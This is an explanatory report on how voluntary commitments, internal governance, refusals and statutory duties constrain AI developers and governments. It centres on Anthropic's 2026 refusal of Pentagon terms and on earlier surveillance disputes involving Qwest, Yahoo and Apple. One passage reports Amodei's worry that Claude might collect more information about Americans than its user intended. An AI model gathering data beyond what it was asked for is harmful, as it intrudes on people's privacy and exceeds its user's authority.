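# Corporate self-governance and legal duties as constraints on AI developers and governments

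## How a company or a government can be bound

On 27 February 2026, President Donald Trump ordered every US federal agency to stop using the products of Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon would not accept a supplier that kept those limits, and no statute settled which side was right.

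Rosen (2026), in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, traces the dispute to gaps in American law on AI-enabled surveillance and autonomous weapons. Companies have tried to fill such gaps with usage policies, which are contract terms that restrict what customers may do with a model. She considers these a poor substitute for public rules. Usage policies are a form of corporate self-governance, which covers the limits companies adopt for themselves or impose on their customers without a law requiring it. For frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such limits have often served in place of legislation.

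Four kinds of constraint recur in the cases that follow.

- A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that no law requires and no regulator enforces as such. In July 2023, for example, seven companies including Google, Meta and OpenAI promised at the White House to test their AI systems for a list of risks.
- Internal governance means a company's own arrangements for deciding and checking. A board committee that can hold back a new model until its tests are complete is a simple case.
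- A refusal is a decision by a company or its leader not to supply what a government asks for or orders, as in Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms.
- A statutory duty is an obligation that a legislature has put into law and that a public body or a court can enforce. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act forbids companies to deceive consumers, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, can act against those that do.

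### Restraining a developer, restraining a government

A constraint can apply to the developer itself or to a government that wants the developer's technology. Constraints on the developer cover what it trains, how it tests, and when it releases. Constraints on a government rely on the developer, as the supplier, to restrain the government. People often discuss the two together because the same company may promise to test its models and also forbid its customers to spy with them, but a tool that works on one target can fail on the other.

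Much of the difference depends on who performs the act. A developer that promises to test a model before release controls the release, and its own staff know whether the tests took place. If it forbids a ministry to use the model for surveillance, it is restricting someone else's conduct, quite possibly on a classified network. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Anthropic's usage policy for military work as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce the policy by technical means or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

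Internal governance has the same problem. A board can stop a sale, but it has no authority over the customer afterwards. Consumer protection law does not help either, because the FTC can pursue a company that deceives its users but has no comparable role when a defence ministry breaks a promise to a supplier.

Some constraints also bind governments but not companies. As Tillipman (2026) points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches applies to the government regardless of contract terms. The amendment does not limit what a private company may train. Some statutory duties also apply only to officials. Under the procurement law that the Pentagon used against Anthropic, the secretary must consult relevant officials before excluding a supplier, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably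 available, and notify Congress. Governments also have internal rules. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires rigorous testing of lethal autonomous systems before deployment, but Rosen notes that it is departmental policy, not statute, so the Pentagon can change it.

Of the four, refusal is the most unequal in its effect on companies and governments. A developer that refuses to build something restrains itself completely for as long as it keeps refusing, but refusing to supply a government restrains that government only if nobody else will supply the same thing. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence, made this point to Anthropic's leaders on 24 February, when he told them that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

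The two aims can also conflict. In an October 2026 court brief, reported in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, seventeen former national security officials argued that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if it may be excluded for any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes. If they are right, a government that punishes companies for limiting its use of AI also weakens the limits that developers place on themselves. The officials were arguing for one side in a lawsuit, and their claim is a prediction about how companies will behave.

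### Orders and offers

The consequences of a company's refusal depend first on what the government has done. Disobeying a compulsory order carries a legal penalty, whereas a procurement contract starts as an offer, which the company may decline.

FTC investigations are an ordinary example of compulsion. The agency can issue a civil investigative demand, a formal requirement to hand over information. It went to federal court to enforce its demand for records from the dating service OkCupid, and won. A company that keeps resisting after such a ruling risks punishment for contempt of court. Compulsion needs a legal basis, which the company can contest before a judge.

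A company that turns down a contract offer faces no such penalty and in principle loses only the business. Anthropic's main agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, and Dario Amodei, its chief executive, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

In practice, the distinction between an offer and an order soon blurred. At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth set a deadline and named two possible consequences. He would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier on national security grounds. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence, and compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions. This would have turned the offer into an order. Hegseth chose the first option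 and also announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The company estimated that the measures, if they remained fully in force, would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California distinguished between contractual and sovereign power. A government exercises contractual power when it ends a contract or declines to award one, much as a private buyer would. It exercises sovereign power when it forbids third parties to deal with a company, even in matters unrelated to government work. Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* similarly argues that using national security authorities to make a company accept terms it has rejected is coercion, however the action is documented.

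American courts have disagreed on how much of this the law permits. The district court ruled for Anthropic in August 2026, but in September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of the company under a different statute. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (Steptoe, 2026) reports that the judges read that statute as requiring no hostile intent by the supplier. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed that request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). For now, a company that declines a defence contract risks losing more than that contract.

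### Five questions for every case

A constraint's name is a poor guide to its strength. A contract can be weaker than a press release if nobody can tell when the contract has been breached. Asking the same five questions about each case makes the cases comparable.

1. Who wrote the limit? The author chooses the wording, and companies that draft their own promises tend to leave themselves room. The White House pledges of 2023 used words such as "developing" and "prioritizing", which are hard to fail at.
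2. Who can waive it? A company can revise its policy on any working day, and a ministry can revise its directive. Only a legislature can repeal a statute.
3. Who can detect a breach? Sixteen companies eventually signed the White House pledges. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found that, apart from the pledge on public reporting, the text gave the public no means of checking what the companies had done. Some companies simply declared that they had complied, and the researchers at times disagreed.
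4. What follows a breach? The answer may be bad publicity, a payment years later, a court order or a criminal charge. Often it is nothing.
5. Are rivals bound too? A statute covers every company within its scope, whereas a promise covers the company that made it. When competitors stay free, the restrained company bears the cost and the customer may get the product anyway.

### How a promise acquires legal force

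A company that breaks a voluntary public commitment can face consequences under three bodies of law.

Deception law is the most developed of these routes. The FTC treats a statement or omission as deceptive under section 5 if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) explains that the agency does not have to prove intent or that anyone was deceived. However, the FTC cannot directly fine a company for a first violation of section 5. It usually reaches a long-term settlement that lets it monitor the company and fine it if it offends again.

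A law firm commentary, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), applied this reasoning to the White House pledges within days of their announcement. The FTC had already acted against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy programmes, and it judges a promise by the overall impression on an ordinary consumer, so a company cannot rely on vague drafting for protection. According to the commentary, at least the pledges on testing and on reporting a system's limitations were specific enough to enforce, and the American states have nearly identical laws of their own. The FTC later warned AI companies to honour commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", as quoted in MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*.

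The OkCupid case gives an idea of what enforcement amounts to. OkCupid promised in its privacy policy to share users' personal information only with certain kinds of recipient, such as service providers and business partners, unless it informed users and let them opt out. In a March 2026 complaint, the FTC alleged that OkCupid had given an outside company nearly three million user photos, along with location and other data, without restricting their use. The recipient had no business relationship with OkCupid, but asked for the data because OkCupid's founders had invested in it. Straight Arrow's *FTC levies no fines* identifies the recipient as Clarifai, an AI company, and dates the sharing from 2014. The FTC also alleged that OkCupid and its parent group, Match, had concealed the sharing for years and tried to obstruct the investigation.

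The parties settled, and their *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), filed in a federal court in Texas, permanently bars the companies from misrepresenting how OkCupid handles personal data. The companies must keep records and report on their compliance after one year, and the order runs for 20 years. They pay nothing and neither admit nor deny the allegations. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) notes that, unlike many earlier privacy orders, this one requires no continuing compliance programme and no notice to affected users. The main consequence, more than eleven years after the data changed hands, was therefore a ban on repeating conduct that section 5 already prohibited, though a further breach would now also violate a court order.

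The FTC went further in its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo app company that had allegedly turned on face recognition without the consent it had promised to seek and kept photos it had promised to delete. The FTC required Everalbum to delete the photos of users who had closed their accounts, along with the models and algorithms it had developed using its users' photos. Losing a model could hurt an AI developer far more than a fine would.

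It is less certain how far any of this applies to promises about AI safety. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) reports that the FTC still pursues false claims about AI products but has dropped broader theories of harm. In December 2025 it cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, because the tool was not unlawful just because customers might use it to write fake reviews. As currently enforced, Section 5 is therefore close to a rule against lying, which a company can satisfy by promising less, and it imposes no general duty to build safe systems. Safety promises also differ from privacy promises in their audience. A privacy policy informs users about their own data, while a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, may never influence anyone's decision to subscribe.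 A regulator would have to show that it did, or was likely to. The FTC's 2026 inquiry into AI developers may test this.

Under contract law, by contrast, only the other party has the right to complain of a breach. A developer can in principle enforce a usage policy that a customer has accepted, but Tillipman argues that this right is weak in practice against a government. The standard federal procurement rules usually require a contractor to keep performing during a dispute and claim compensation later. Many military AI deals appear to be agreements outside those rules, and in those deals the contractor has only the dispute procedure it negotiated. It may be able to withdraw its product, but by then the forbidden use has already happened.

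A government can also use contracts to bind companies. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that, within 180 days, every Pentagon contract for AI services include a clause permitting "any lawful use". Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) argues that because the Pentagon buys more technology than any other part of the federal government, its contract terms can become de facto rules for the industry. A legislature would have had to debate such a rule before adopting it.

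Securities law protects people who buy a company's shares. A company that makes materially false statements to investors can face action from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, and lawsuits from the investors. Shadow AI Watch, a website that tracks AI enforcement, cites a law firm's April 2026 analysis that lists the SEC's pursuit of "AI washing" (exaggerated claims about AI in investor disclosures) among the main federal tools. In theory, the same law covers a developer that tells investors it follows a safety procedure when it does not. Investors would still have to show that the falsehood mattered to the investment, so the law may not cover a broken safety promise that endangers the public without affecting the share price.

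## Surveillance demands on telephone companies, Yahoo and Apple

Governments pressed communications companies for customers' data long before approaching any AI developer. The public record of four disputes since 2001 is detailed enough to show how much the companies' resistance achieved. In the earliest, the US government asked telephone companies for help but did not order them to give it. Yahoo and Apple faced orders, and judges heard their disputes.

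### Qwest and the telephone companies

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, to collect calls and call records without the court orders that federal law normally required. The NSA needed the telephone companies' help because the calls ran through their equipment. According to CBS News, USA Today reported in 2006 that large telephone companies had begun sharing records of tens of millions of customers' calls with the NSA soon after the attacks. Such records list who called whom and when, but not what anyone said. Verizon and BellSouth, two of the companies named, disputed the report, and the newspaper later conceded that it could not confirm that they had taken part.

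Joseph Nacchio, then chief executive of Qwest, the main telephone company in much of the American West, said his company refused the request for records. By his lawyer's account, Nacchio learned that the request had no legal authorization and that officials did not want to use any legal process, including the special court for intelligence surveillance. He concluded that handing over the records would violate the privacy rules of the Telecommunications Act. Qwest was thus relying on a statutory duty rather than its own policy, and a court order would presumably have been enough for it to comply.

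What happened to Qwest afterwards is disputed. In April 2007 a jury convicted Nacchio on 19 counts of insider trading over his sales of Qwest shares, and the judge sentenced him to six years in prison. ABC News' *Ex-Qwest CEO* (2007) reports that he defended himself partly by saying he had expected good earnings in 2001 because he was counting on multibillion-dollar NSA contracts. In court documents made public that October, he claimed that he had refused an NSA request at a meeting on 27 February 2001, and that the NSA and other agencies then denied Qwest contracts.

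The claim has several weaknesses. According to Harper's Magazine (2007), the meeting took place more than six months before the attacks, but Nacchio had earlier spoken of refusing a request for call records in late 2001. Redactions hide the subject of the request throughout the documents, as CBS News noted, so outsiders cannot tell whether the two refusals concerned the same thing. The trial judge did not let Nacchio argue retaliation, so the jury never weighed it. *Govt. Account Contradicts Nacchio's NSA Allegations* (Henson, 2007) reported that documents the court unsealed later in October 2007 contradicted his account of the lost contracts.

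An appeals panel overturned Nacchio's conviction in 2008 because the judge had excluded a defence expert, but the full appeals court reinstated it in 2009 and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Nacchio went to prison, and after his release in 2013 he described the prosecution as retaliation. No court has found that it was. There is reasonably good evidence that Qwest refused, but the evidence that the government punished it comes mainly from Nacchio, who had an obvious motive to make that claim.

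Meanwhile, customers had filed about forty lawsuits against companies they believed had cooperated. In July 2008 Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act, which required a court to dismiss a suit once the attorney general certified that the company had received a written assurance that the president had authorised the surveillance and that it was lawful. The judge could check whether substantial evidence supported the certification, but not whether the assurance had been correct. A federal judge in San Francisco dismissed the suits in 2009 and appeals failed, so no court decided whether the companies had broken the law.

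Supporters of the immunity argued that the companies had acted in good faith in an emergency, and that companies facing ruinous lawsuits would hesitate to help with lawful surveillance. Both arguments have some force, but the act also removed the main financial reason for a company to insist on proper legal process. Qwest had asked for legal authority while its rivals had apparently settled for assurances, and after 2008 the rivals were no worse off. Newspapers exposed the collection, but Congress decided the companies' liability, and it forgave their past breaches of a duty it had itself imposed.

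### Yahoo's secret challenge

The Protect America Act of August 2007 gave part of the warrantless surveillance a statutory basis. It let the attorney general and the director of national intelligence authorise surveillance of people they reasonably believed to be outside the United States, for up to a year at a time and without a warrant for each target. They could also issue directives requiring communications companies to assist. Yahoo refused to comply with the directives it received, and the government moved to compel it in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (*In re Directives to Yahoo!, Inc. Pursuant to Section 105B*). That court sits in secret and ordinarily hears only the government's side.

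Yahoo argued that the directives violated its customers' Fourth Amendment rights against unreasonable searches. The surveillance could reach Americans who wrote to or heard from a foreign target, or who became targets themselves while travelling abroad. Yahoo contended that the government needed a warrant for such surveillance, and that even if it did not, the searches were unreasonable because no judge reviewed officials' choice of targets beforehand.

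The court ruled for the government in the spring of 2008 and refused to suspend its order while Yahoo appealed. The government threatened fines of $250,000 a day. ITPro's *Yahoo reveals fine threats of up to $250,000 by US government* describes a May 2008 document according to which the daily fine would have doubled every week that Yahoo refused to comply. The total would have reached about $26 million after four weeks and about $1.8 billion after ten. After twelve weeks it would have exceeded Yahoo's 2007 revenue of just under $7 billion. Even a company rich enough to pay the first fines could not have waited out an appeal on those terms. Yahoo began to comply under threat of contempt while its appeal was pending.

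Yahoo lost the appeal on 22 August 2008. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review held that the warrant requirement has an exception for surveillance that serves national security and targets people reasonably believed to be abroad. The surveillance still had to be reasonable, and in deciding that it was, the judges relied heavily on the executive's internal safeguards. These included procedures for choosing targets, limits on keeping Americans' communications, and a requirement that the attorney general find probable cause before the government targeted an American overseas. Yahoo objected that these safeguards left too much to officials' discretion, but the judges saw no evidence of abuse and presumed that officials would follow their own rules.

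After its defeat, Yahoo became one of the first companies to supply data to PRISM, an NSA programme that gave the government access to users' emails, chats and search histories, The Intercept (2014) reports. It also cites a Washington Post report that the government used the ruling to press other companies into complying. Google, YouTube, AOL and Skype were among those that later provided data. A company that challenges an order and loses can therefore weaken its competitors' position, because the government gains a precedent it can cite to them.

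For years the public could not follow Yahoo's case. The court published an unclassified version of the appeal ruling on 15 January 2009, without Yahoo's name. The legal briefs and further parts of the ruling were not released until 11 September 2014, a year after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents about PRISM. A transcript of the oral argument followed that November, according to a notice from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Yahoo's general counsel, Ron Bell, wrote that parts of the documents were still classified and unknown even to his own team, according to Common Dreams' *How US Govt Bullied Yahoo! over NSA Access to User Data* (2014).

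A court decided Yahoo's case. There was no publicity to influence the outcome, and Yahoo could not afford to hold out for long against a doubling fine.

### Apple and the San Bernardino phone

In December 2015 a married couple, Syed Rizwan Farook and Tashfeen Malik, shot and killed 14 people and injured 22 in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone that Farook's employer had issued to him. The phone was locked with a passcode that Apple did not have, and it could be set to erase its data after ten wrong guesses.

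On 16 February 2016, federal magistrate judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to write software that would disable the erase function, remove the delays between passcode guesses and let the FBI submit guesses electronically. The FBI could then have tried every possible passcode. The judge issued the order without first hearing Apple, but she allowed it to seek relief if compliance would be unreasonably burdensome, as The IP Law Blog explains.

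The legal basis was the All Writs Act, which dates from 1789. It lets federal courts issue "all writs necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions" if they are consistent with the principles of law. The act does not mention telephones or encryption, or specify whom a court may compel to help. In 1977 the Supreme Court relied on it to uphold an order requiring a telephone company to help the FBI install a device for recording dialled numbers. The justices weighed how closely the company was connected to the matter, how much the order burdened it, and whether the government needed its help.

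On 25 February Apple (2016) asked the court to vacate the order. It made four main arguments.

- Congress had already decided which companies must make their systems accessible to investigators, in a 1994 law on telephone wiretaps, and had left companies like Apple out. A court could not use a general statute to impose a duty that the legislature had withheld.
- The order failed the 1977 test. Apple had no connection to the crime, and it would have to create a product that did not exist. It estimated that the work would take six to ten engineers between two and four weeks.
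- Computer code is a form of speech, so an order to write code that Apple objected to would violate the First Amendment.
- The order would not stop at one phone. Prosecutors elsewhere would soon ask for the same software in ordinary cases, and "Once the floodgates open, they cannot be closed", as ABA Journal's *Apple moves to vacate court order requiring it to develop software* quotes the motion.

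The government replied that Apple should comply because it still had the technical ability to do so. Apple did have that ability in 2016. It had designed the phone so that it could not read the contents, but it could still write and sign new software that the phone would accept. Its refusal therefore rested partly on the phone's engineering and partly on a choice that a judge could overrule.

On 29 February, during the dispute, James Orenstein, a federal magistrate judge in Brooklyn, reached the opposite conclusion and refused to make Apple unlock an iPhone in a drug case. He held that the All Writs Act did not let courts grant powers that Congress had considered and declined to enact, and that the burden on Apple would have been unreasonable anyway. His ruling did not bind Pym or any other judge.

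The California dispute never reached a ruling. On 21 March, a day before the hearing, the government asked for a postponement because an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way into the phone. A week later the government reported that it had retrieved the data and no longer needed Apple's help, and Pym vacated her order. In April prosecutors also dropped their appeal in the New York case, after someone supplied the passcode. American courts decide only live disputes, so no higher court could rule on whether the All Writs Act allows such orders, and the government could still make the argument in later cases.

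The dispute ended because someone other than Apple could open the phone. In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general found that an FBI technical unit had begun asking outside vendors for help only days before the government went to court, and that one vendor was already close to a solution. Publicity also mattered, though less directly. Unlike Yahoo, Apple was not under a secrecy order, so its chief executive, Tim Cook, could make the company's case in an open letter to customers. The letter turned a request about one phone into a national argument.

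### The UK's notice on encrypted backups

Apple's second dispute was over a technical capability notice, which the UK home secretary can give a company under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Such a notice may require the company to change its services so that the authorities can obtain data. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, the government can enforce it by injunction, and the company may not disclose that it exists. On 7 February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Apple had received one in January.

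The notice reportedly targeted Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that extends end-to-end encryption to backups, photos, notes and other files on iCloud, Apple's storage service. With the feature on, only the user holds the keys, so Apple cannot read the files. According to the Post, the notice required a blanket ability to view encrypted material from users worldwide.

Later that month Apple announced that it was withdrawing the feature from the UK. IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order* reports that the company repeated that it had never built "a backdoor or master key" and never would. The withdrawal kept that promise but left British users less protected, because without the feature Apple holds the keys to the affected iCloud files and can hand over data in response to a valid legal request. For those users, the Home Office obtained much of the access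 it was reported to want, without Apple having to build anything. Messages, calls and some other data stayed end-to-end encrypted, and users in other countries kept the feature. The Post had already reported that withdrawing the feature from the UK would not meet the demand for access elsewhere.

Apple also challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about British surveillance. The first dispute was over secrecy, because the Home Office asked the tribunal not even to announce that a hearing would take place. Singh and Johnson (2025), in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, refused, calling an unannounced hearing "a truly extraordinary step". They accepted that they had to defer to the government's view of national security unless it was irrational or legally flawed, but still rejected its case for hiding the parties'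 names. By then, Privacy International and Liberty, two British campaign groups, had brought their own claim.

The most effective pressure on the Home Office seems to have come from the US government. President Trump compared the demand to something you hear about with China. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, announced that the UK had agreed to drop it. The same month, the FTC warned American technology companies that weakening Americans' encryption for a foreign government could breach section 5 of the FTC Act, in which case Apple would have faced penalties in the US for complying with the British demand.

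Gabbard's announcement was premature at best. A tribunal document of 27 August 2025 still described obligations that applied "globally in respect of the relevant data categories of all iCloud users", according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data*. The document used assumed facts, which let the judges argue about the law in public without confirming what the notice contained. On 1 October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September that covered only British users. Two senior British officials told the newspaper that the US administration was no longer pressing Britain to withdraw the order. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim that month because circumstances had changed, and Apple filed a second in July 2026.

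On 19 November 2026 the tribunal ruled that the parties could say publicly that the home secretary had given Apple a technical capability notice, as most people following the case already believed. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), who confirmed the notice in their ruling, found that the government had failed to show how confirmation would harm national security, since it had repeatedly departed from its own policy of neither confirming nor denying. They inferred that ministers, senior officials or advisers had authorised briefings to the press. The government had also allowed Apple to brief senior US officials. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*, reports that the judges also noted that people could learn of the notice by asking Google's chatbot.

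The ruling did not affect the notice itself, whose contents remain secret for now, and Advanced Data Protection remains unavailable in the UK. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple has five grounds of challenge, and the tribunal can decide the first two entirely in public: whether the power covers interception outside the UK, and whether the government can use it to regulate the security that a company offers its customers. If it can, a British government could forbid Apple or any other company to sell a product because the product is too secure.

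No court has yet decided whether the notice is lawful. Judging by public reports, publicity and American diplomacy narrowed the demand from the whole world to the UK. Apple's wealth also mattered, because the company could afford to withdraw a feature from a large market and to litigate for two years.

### The five questions applied

The limits at stake in these disputes came from very different authors, and the answers to the other questions vary accordingly.

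| | Telephone companies | Yahoo | Apple, San Bernardino | Apple, UK notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the limit? | Congress, in privacy and surveillance statutes | The framers of the Fourth Amendment, though judges decide what it means | Apple, in the phone's software | Apple, in the design of its encrypted storage |
| Who could waive it? | Congress, which forgave past breaches | Nobody by ordinary law, but a court found an exception | Apple, or a court that could order new software | Apple, or the home secretary with a commissioner's approval |
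| Who could detect a breach? | The companies and the NSA, until newspapers reported it | Yahoo, the government and a secret court | The public, because the order was public | Apple and the government; users would see only a missing feature |
| What followed a breach? | Lawsuits, then immunity | Nothing, because the courts found no breach | Nothing; the FBI got in without Apple | Possibly US action for deceiving customers, if Apple had secretly weakened the encryption |
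| Were rivals bound too? | By the statutes, yes, but most reportedly cooperated | Yes, and the ruling helped the government against them | No; each maker chose its own design | Any operator can receive a notice, and the public cannot tell which have |

Apple's technical limits were the only ones that worked without anyone's cooperation. When only the user holds the encryption keys, Apple cannot give a government readable files even under a court order, so the government has to make Apple change the product. Qwest and Yahoo held readable data, so their customers depended entirely on whether the company would refuse and whether the courts would support it. Both Apple disputes show that a government can still try to get around a technical limit through the company that maintains it, but it has to demand more, and the demand is harder to justify.

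### What secrecy keeps out of the record

The four cases are not a fair sample, because the public usually hears nothing when a company quietly obeys a demand, or when it objects privately and the government drops the demand. Newspapers exposed the telephone companies, the Yahoo papers emerged after the Snowden leaks, Apple publicised the San Bernardino order itself, and someone told the Washington Post about the British notice.

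Quiet compliance is probably the much larger omission. Prosecutors in the New York case said that Apple had obeyed at least 70 earlier orders to help extract data from iPhones, and it objected only after Orenstein asked for its views. Reuters reported in 2016 that Yahoo had secretly built software the year before to search all its customers' incoming email for information that US intelligence officials wanted. According to the report, Yahoo's executives chose not to fight the order partly because they expected to lose. Yahoo called the report misleading. If the report was accurate, Yahoo's defeat in its earlier secret challenge may help explain why it complied.

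Company refusals can also stay secret, because the Home Office does not publish how many technical capability notices it has issued to each company. David Davis, a senior Conservative MP, has called on it to tell Parliament how many secret orders exist, according to Computer Weekly's *WhatsApp is refused right to intervene in Apple legal action*. In the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the British information regulator upheld the Home Office's refusal to say, in response to a freedom of information request, whether it held information about a notice to Apple. The public would therefore not know if another company had persuaded the Home Office to withdraw a notice, or had built what the Home Office demanded.

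Differences in wealth between companies distort the record further. Apple could hire leading barristers and keep its business running while it fought, but Lavabit, a small American email provider, could not. In August 2013 a court fined Lavabit $5,000 a day for failing to hand over its encryption keys in usable form. Its owner surrendered the keys and closed the service, and he could not tell his customers why.

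The companies' own accounts also call for some caution. Yahoo and Apple sell services that depend on trust, so they gain from publicising their resistance and have little reason to advertise their cooperation. After the November ruling, by contrast, a British government spokesperson said that Apple had been helping the police and intelligence agencies for years, according to The News International's *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data*.

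For these reasons, nobody can calculate from the public record how often companies refuse surveillance demands or how often a refusal works. The cases are better evidence of what can happen when a company refuses. Disputes over contracts are easier to observe because surveillance gag orders do not normally cover them. In 2018, for example, Google employees openly protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. When a contract is classified, however, the public may learn of a refusal only if one of the parties announces it.

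## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic announced its refusal publicly and then sued, so outsiders know far more about this dispute than about most disagreements over classified work. The fullest account is an order of 27 August 2026 by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who ruled for Anthropic. Its chronology rests largely on undisputed facts, but many of them come from statements by Anthropic's staff. A federal appeals court in Washington later drew a different conclusion from much of the same history.

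### From cleared supplier to supply chain risk

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic built for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. The usage policy for this work always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both bans were in place when the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency cleared Anthropic for Top Secret projects after 18 months of vetting, and when the Pentagon's AI office signed its main agreement with the company in July 2025.

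The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon were discussing how to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, an internal Pentagon platform. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the Washington case, dates these discussions to September. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses".

Between 4 December and 4 March, Amodei traded emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering and its technology chief. The emails became public at the end of June 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight*, concludes from them that the two men were really arguing about who decides how the military uses frontier AI. Lin reports that their tone stayed civil throughout.

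On 9 January Hegseth issued his "any lawful use" memorandum. One of its headings was "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The memorandum presumably left Michael little room to grant one supplier an exception. Amodei nevertheless sent him a detailed defence of Anthropic's proposed limits on 15 January. He wrote that the limits reflected how the models behave and fail, and that Anthropic was not second-guessing the Pentagon's operational expertise.

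Meanwhile, both sides made their case in public. In January, Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times in February. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying the Pentagon would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

The two men met on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns "understandable" and did not say the models were unsafe or compromised. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. On Thursday, Amodei replied in a public statement that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

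Trump posted his order to federal agencies at 3:47 p.m. on the Friday, before the deadline, allowing the Pentagon and some others six months to phase out Claude. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk. The formal designations, under two different statutes, are dated 3 March.

### What Anthropic gave up and what it kept

By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for military work already allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some kinds of intelligence collection. In the talks before its refusal, the company agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions and kept only its bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

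Both limits are narrower than they may sound. The first covers only Americans, and in the statement Anthropic published on 26 February, Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. The second covers weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei described partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, as vital to the defence of democracy.

Amodei justified the limit on weapons by arguing that models like Claude make mistakes, which in a weapon could kill American troops or civilians. He also argued that such weapons lack the judgement of trained soldiers and need a kind of oversight that does not yet exist. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and said the Pentagon had not taken up Anthropic's offer to work with it on making them more reliable. Anthropic could therefore drop this limit once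 the technology improved without contradicting itself. Until then, the practical question is who should judge whether a model is ready. The Pentagon knows its weapons and tests every model before deployment, while Anthropic knows more about how its models go wrong.

Anthropic justified its limit on surveillance mainly by pointing to gaps in the law. American agencies can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI can combine millions of these records, which may each reveal little, into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and at very low cost per person. Amodei argued that legislators had not written existing law with this in mind. In his emails he also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Better models would ease that worry, but because they would also be better at surveillance,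 they would strengthen the main argument, which only a change in the law would answer.

### The Pentagon's reasons

The Pentagon denied wanting to do either thing Anthropic had banned. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military "has no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement (Toropin and O'Brien, 2026, *Dario Amodei says he ‘cannot in good conscience’ bow to Pentagon’s demands*). He objected to any company dictating how the military makes operational decisions.

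The principle is serious because, unlike the head of an AI company, a president and his defence secretary answer to voters, Congress and the courts for how they fight. Amodei himself wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. There is also a practical problem, since somebody has to decide what counts as "mass" surveillance or as "autonomous", and an officer who is unsure may have to hold back or consult the supplier at a bad moment.

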